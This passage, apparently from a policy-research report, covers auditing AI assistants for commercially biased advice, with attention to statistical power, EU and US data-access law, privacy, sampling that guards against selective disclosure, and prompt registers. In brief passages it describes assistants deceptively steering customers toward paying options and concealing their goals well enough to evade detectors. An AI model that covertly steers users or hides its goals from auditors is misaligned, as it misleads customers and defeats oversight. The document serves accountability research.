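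The promotional network allows a better test. Its articles on Bilibili reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title 1,394 times, about half of them within an hour. An auditor could check that the texts match and see which copy Wenxin cites. A strong preference for the Baijiahao copies would show that the platform affects which copy gets cited. To separate commercial favouring from better indexing, the auditor would also need to know whether Baidu's search engine had both copies available and how it ranked them.

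Even then, the auditor would not know whether anyone at Baidu intended the preference. Useful evidence of intent would be an instruction, a sales forecast like Practice Fusion's, or a record showing that managers learned of a distortion and kept it. Conversations alone are weak evidence, as the failed attempts to detect concealed operator goals showed. Sellers' intent can be unclear too. Tang and colleagues point out that a brand may have bought promotion without knowing how its agency would carry it out.

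### When an audit finds no distortion

An audit can also miss a distortion. If a test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, finding nothing lowers a 10% probability of distortion to about 2%. With 20% power, the same result lowers it only to about 9%.

In the network study, the clients' naming rate was 16 points below that of the leading brands, but the 334 answers came from only 14 questions. Once this is taken into account, the difference could be anywhere from 37 points below to 7 points above. An auditor who reported "no significant difference" would be concealing that the difference could be very large. Reporting the range is more informative, for example that the fee changes Northgate's share by no more than 2 points in either direction.

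A broken test can also produce a null result. *TourMart* checked its simulated travel assistants for failures such as refusals and repeated templates before interpreting their effect on travellers. With the default prompt, 55.9% of one model's messages counted as refusals. An assistant that declines to recommend anything cannot steer travellers towards options that pay a higher commission, but it may start to once the operator fixes the prompt.

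Opposing effects are harder to spot. Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, studied how adding text aimed at women changed who saw an advertisement on Meta. They compared the original advertisement with the new one and with a third version, in which Meta's delivery algorithm received the new targeting information but users saw the original. The algorithm's response raised women's share of views by 2.07 percentage points, and the visible text lowered it by 0.68. Comparing only the first two versions would have shown just the net rise of 1.39 points.

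Pal and Susarla warn against statistically adjusting for the audience, because the new advertisement changed it. An assistant's past recommendations can change a bank's reviews in the same way. Comparing only replies that cite the same web pages would be a similar mistake, because it would remove any effect the fee has on which pages the assistant reads.

Effects can also cancel out between customers. Suppose Northgate pays a fee only for customers with large balances. The assistant might recommend Northgate 6 percentage points more often to them and 6 points less often to everyone else, sending those customers to another bank that pays fees. If the two groups are the same size, Northgate's overall share does not change, even though the fees have distorted the advice to both. To find this, the auditor would have to measure the groups separately and also count recommendations of the other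 bank.

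## What data auditors can obtain

In the last example, fees moved wealthy customers towards Northgate and everyone else towards another bank, while Northgate's overall share stayed the same. To discover this, an auditor would need to know customers' balances and which banks pay for which customers. The assistant's replies contain neither, so the auditor depends on what the operator agrees or is legally required to disclose.

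| Access | Methods it permits | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries only | Counting recommendations, comparing them with merit, tracking them over time, paired tests with an invented incentive | Fees, the system prompt, real users' histories |
| Donated user records | The same counts and comparisons on real conversations, checks for special treatment of test accounts | Conversations of people who did not volunteer |
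| Sampled conversation logs | Prevalence estimates, comparisons between tiers and groups of customers | Which options pay, and why a reply favoured one |
| System prompts, commission tables and version histories | Tests of known partners, dose-response, before-and-after comparisons with exact dates | The effect on users, unless the auditor also has replies |
| Randomised experiments inside the service | Direct estimates of distortion, outcome tests on real customers | Incentives that acted in training, unless the developer supplies another model |

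A commission table can be more useful to an auditor than a million conversations. An auditor who knows which 20 of 2,000 brands pay commissions can test for bias toward those 20 as a group, though the table alone doesn't show whether commissions change the assistant's replies.

Auditors can obtain more than the text of a reply from public queries. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also recorded the network traffic behind the consumer websites, which included search activity and the data underlying ChatGPT's product displays. ChatGPT's API lists both the pages that its search returned and the pages that the answer cited, so an auditor can compare them. If Northgate's pages make up 20% of the pages returned and 50% of those cited, something after the search is favouring Northgate. Gemini's API lists only the sources used in the answer, so an auditor could not use it to make this comparison.

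### What European law opens up

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to meet the additional duties. The Commission will supervise ChatGPT with Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

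It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function does not necessarily search the web, and that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search are only some of its users there. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. The duties might therefore not cover a recommendation for a bank account that ChatGPT makes without searching.

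OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list "a high level of consumer protection" among the rights at stake, so biased product advice can qualify as a systemic risk. The audit checks whether a company has met its duties under the DSA, so the auditor could criticise a risk assessment that ignored biased advice. But the law does not specifically require anyone to measure the bias.

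OpenAI must also publish a repository of its advertisements that shows who paid for them. The DSA does not require the repository to list prices, and a commission on a recommendation that isn't an advertisement would not appear there.

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. Researchers at non-profit organisations can use Article 40(12) to obtain data that anyone can see in the service's interface. Article 40(4) covers internal data, and applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and promise to publish their results free of charge. A marketing agency such as Seer Interactive would probably not qualify for either route.

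The rules do not say outright whether internal data include conversation logs or commercial terms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what researchers can request:

- records of what individual users saw and how they engaged with it
- data used to personalise recommendations
- cost per click and other measures of advertising prices
- results of A/B tests of new features
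- prices, quantities and characteristics of goods or services that the company provides or intermediates

Conversation logs fit the first example reasonably well. Commission rates are harder to fit to the examples, because a commission is the price of a sale, not of the goods. The regulation presents its examples as current ones that may change, so commission rates are not excluded just because they are not listed. A researcher who needs them to study a risk to consumers could argue for access but may not get it.

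The entry on A/B tests may be the most valuable. If OpenAI compared users with and without advertisements before a launch and kept the assistant's replies, a researcher could request the results of a randomised experiment that no outsider could run. But OpenAI can object to a request for data that do not exist, so this request would fail if the company had recorded only clicks and user ratings.

Applying for data is slow. The coordinator, which for ChatGPT is the Irish regulator, has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. If it disputes the coordinator's answer, mediation can add up to 65 working days. A disputed application made in early January 2027 might not produce data before late August, by which time OpenAI may have replaced the model. Researchers should therefore ask for logs from fixed dates. Under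 the regulation, companies are also expected to supply documentation such as changelogs with the data, which helps.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their team's failed request for TikTok data on paid political content, including hidden influencer marketing. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the application portal opened in October 2025. The Dutch regulator could only give an opinion, and the Irish regulator rejected the application in February on five of seven criteria. Although both universities employed the researchers full time, the researchers failed to prove their status because their documents were not in one of the Irish authority's official languages. They concluded that an application is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

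Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40(4) access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites, so approval is possible. No equivalent study of commercial steering appears to exist yet.

Applicants must also request specific data without knowing what the company holds, a problem described in *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025). The regulation addresses this with a public catalogue of each company's data. The catalogue focuses on risks the company itself has identified, so a company that does not consider biased advice a risk may leave out the relevant records. Researchers can still request data that the catalogue omits, if they can guess that the data exist.

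Article 40 applies only to the 28 designated services. A bank that runs its own assistant on a rented model is very unlikely to be one of them.

### What American law opens up

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 40. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, about companion chatbots. The FTC was mainly concerned about harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement, an incentive that can distort advice, but not about commissions or paid placement. Its earlier orders, from January 2024, concerned the effect on competition of investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies.

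The FTC can also investigate deception. It could demand OpenAI's internal records if it suspected that advertisements influenced ChatGPT's answers, contrary to the company's promise. Such an investigation would address commercial distortion more directly than any safety inquiry. However, outside auditors would see only what became public.

The best-known new state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. These requirements cover only safety risks, so they don't apply to an assistant that recommends an overpriced bank account.

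New York City's Local Law 144 is a closer model for auditing advice. It forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the employer publishes a summary. A similar law for AI assistants could require operators to publish the share of recommendations that go to options that pay them and the share that go to options that do not. An auditor could use these shares to decide what to investigate, but they would not prove distortion, for the reasons that apply to any comparison with merit.

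### Privacy, trade secrets and terms of service

People tell assistants about debts, illnesses and failing marriages, and removing names from a conversation does not always hide who wrote it. One answer is to release counts instead of conversations, with random noise added so that nobody can confidently infer whether a particular person is in the data. Statisticians call this differential privacy. In a standard version, where each person contributes one conversation, the noise stays within this limit 95% of the time:

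limit = ln(20) / ε

Here, a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 30. An error of 30 changes Northgate's share by only 0.3 percentage points in a group of 10,000 customers, but by 30 points in a group of 100 customers who have recently lost their jobs. The method can therefore hide distortion that affects small groups.

Researchers can also analyse the records in a secure room, physical or virtual, without taking them away. Under the EU regulation, the room's operator must give each researcher an individual login, keep a log of access and provide enough computing power for the project. Researchers can read and label conversations there, which they need to do to measure an AI judge's error rates and could not do with published counts. However, other researchers cannot easily check the work, because they cannot see the same data.

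According to Prighter's copy of the relevant part of the DSA, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a company may also ask the coordinator to amend a request if disclosure would significantly endanger confidential information, such as trade secrets. The company must then propose an alternative. Under the regulation, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusal, though they may justify stricter security.

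Auditors can often work without exact commission amounts. To test whether larger commissions produce larger shifts in advice, an auditor needs to know only how the commissions rank, so the operator could replace £20, £40 and £60 with "low", "medium" and "high". The auditor would need the exact amounts to estimate how much each extra pound of commission changes the advice.

Terms of service also hinder public queries, because companies commonly forbid automated collection and can block accounts or sue. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected replies from the consumer websites with a modified browser tool, sending requests through changing residential internet addresses in the Netherlands. An auditor with permission would not need to make its requests look as if they came from different households.

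In the EU, a decision against the social network X has weakened such bans. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports the Commission's view that a contractual ban on independent access is "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". Eligible researchers may therefore collect public data automatically, without asking first. They need not belong to an institution or be based in the EU.

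The same reasoning should help auditors of ChatGPT once its duties begin. But X's posts already exist when a researcher collects them, whereas ChatGPT writes a reply only when somebody asks. OpenAI could argue that a right to collect public data does not include a right to make its service generate thousands of new replies. The X decision did not have to address that argument.

Where no such law applies, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers voluntarily promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The proposal concerns safety research, so a company could adopt it and still exclude tests of its commercial behaviour. An auditor of advice would need a promise that also covers such tests.

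### Records that the audited company chooses

Even generous access can mislead auditors if the company selects the records. Suppose 3,500 of 10,000 conversations recommend Northgate, and the company removes half of those 3,500 before handing over the rest. Northgate's share falls from 35% to 21% (1,750 of 8,250), and no statistical test on the remaining conversations would reveal the omission.

The auditor should therefore draw the sample. Each day, the operator could give the auditor a list of conversation numbers with a cryptographic hash of each conversation, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The auditor later picks numbers at random, and the operator must produce those conversations. If 1% of them have been lost or changed, a sample of 300 will include at least one with a probability of

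1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

A hash does not prove that the list was complete when it was hashed. The auditor can test this by having volunteers hold 300 conversations with the assistant and then checking that all of them are on the list. If the operator leaves out 1% of conversations at random, the auditor again has about a 95% chance of catching it. An operator that leaves out only certain kinds of conversation is harder to catch, so the volunteers should ask about the products and situations where distortion is most likely.

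The operator must also log the details an auditor needs to find where in the system the distortion arose. A conversation log may include the assistant's recommendation of Northgate but not the other accounts the ranking program considered, or the fee each one carried at the time. Usually nobody can reconstruct those details afterwards.

### Is outside querying enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. They compare it with white-box access to a model's parameters and internal calculations, and with "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results. An auditor with only black-box access can miss rare failures, because nobody can try every input, and will find it hard to study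 the parts of a system separately or work out how to fix a problem. White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently and retrain the model to expose behaviour that ordinary questions do not bring out.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) are more favourable to outside querying. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test and conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, which balances the need for evidence against secrecy, privacy and cost. How much more access auditors need depends on the hypothesis.

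Jiang and colleagues favor auditing from the outside because it needs no cooperation from the developer or operator, so it also covers models whose owners disclose nothing. They suggest the auditor could be a consumer-protection body reading transcripts, a browser extension on the customer's side or a platform that hosts many companies' assistants. But their own detectors could not reliably attribute a push to the operator when the assistant had instructions to hide its goal, which supports Casper and colleagues' argument.

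More recent work also shows that API replies can differ from what consumers see, so an auditor with unlimited black-box access to the API may still be unable to measure the consumer service.

Cen and Alur's approach is more useful for commercial distortion. Querying an assistant from outside can be enough to show that it favours certain brands. It can also support a claim about the cause if an incentive starts on a known date and reaches only some users, but not if the incentive is secret, never changes or influenced the assistant during training.

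Auditors often need other data more than they need the model's parameters. If a ranking program puts fee-payers first, the language model's parameters may contain no trace of the fee, and an auditor would learn far more from the commission table and the ranking code. An incentive that acted during training may leave a trace in the parameters, but an auditor would still usually learn more from a second model trained without that incentive.

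Even an auditor with full internal access needs to query the assistant from outside. These queries are the only evidence the company does not supply, so they are the best check that the system it opened for inspection is the one its customers use.

### Goal registers and system-prompt audits

A register could reveal secret incentives if each operator recorded what its assistant should promote, who benefits and what they pay. An auditor would then know which options to test and when each incentive began. If an assistant strongly preferred a brand missing from the register, a regulator would have reason to ask questions.

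A register of operators' goals, like a leaked system prompt, would not show how strongly a goal affects advice. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the open-source models' push rate rose from 54.1% to 62.5% when the prompt described the goal as approved company policy. It rose to 69.3% when the prompt instead offered the models 100 points for success and told them to consider what the customer wanted and feared. All three prompts could have the same entry in a register, "promote the travel voucher". The operator should therefore also file the prompt's wording and, preferably, the result of a paired test.

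Some incentives would be missing from the register because nobody wrote them down as goals. A developer that trains on users' approval, for example, may not think of itself as promoting flattery. The register should therefore also list what the training reward and the ranking program optimise. Access could be limited to regulators, which would protect commercial terms but leave customers no better informed.

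Lin and colleagues propose an independent review of system prompts. Operators would submit their prompts before launch, and auditors would check them in confidence for manipulation, conflicts of interest and other problems. Prompts that passed could receive a public certificate, and operators whose prompts failed would receive a report on what to fix. Confidentiality matters because a published prompt can help attackers manipulate an assistant. The review would also partly satisfy users, nearly 90% of whom wanted more transparency about system prompts in a survey that the researchers cite.

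The method would need changes before it could address commercial distortion. It classifies instructions under eight headings, such as truthfulness, privacy and manipulation, but has no separate heading for conflicts of interest. It also scores each instruction +1 for protecting users or −1 for working against them, regardless of how many people the instruction affects. An instruction to recommend Northgate first could change thousands of recommendations, but it would carry the same weight as one that affects hardly anyone.

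Review before launch is also limited because an operator can change its prompt the day after passing. Many assistants assemble part of the prompt for each request, for example by adding current offers. A certificate should therefore apply to a specific version, identified by its hash, and the log should record the hash of the full prompt and product data behind every reply. An auditor could then see whether the certified version was in use and compare Northgate's share before and after each change.
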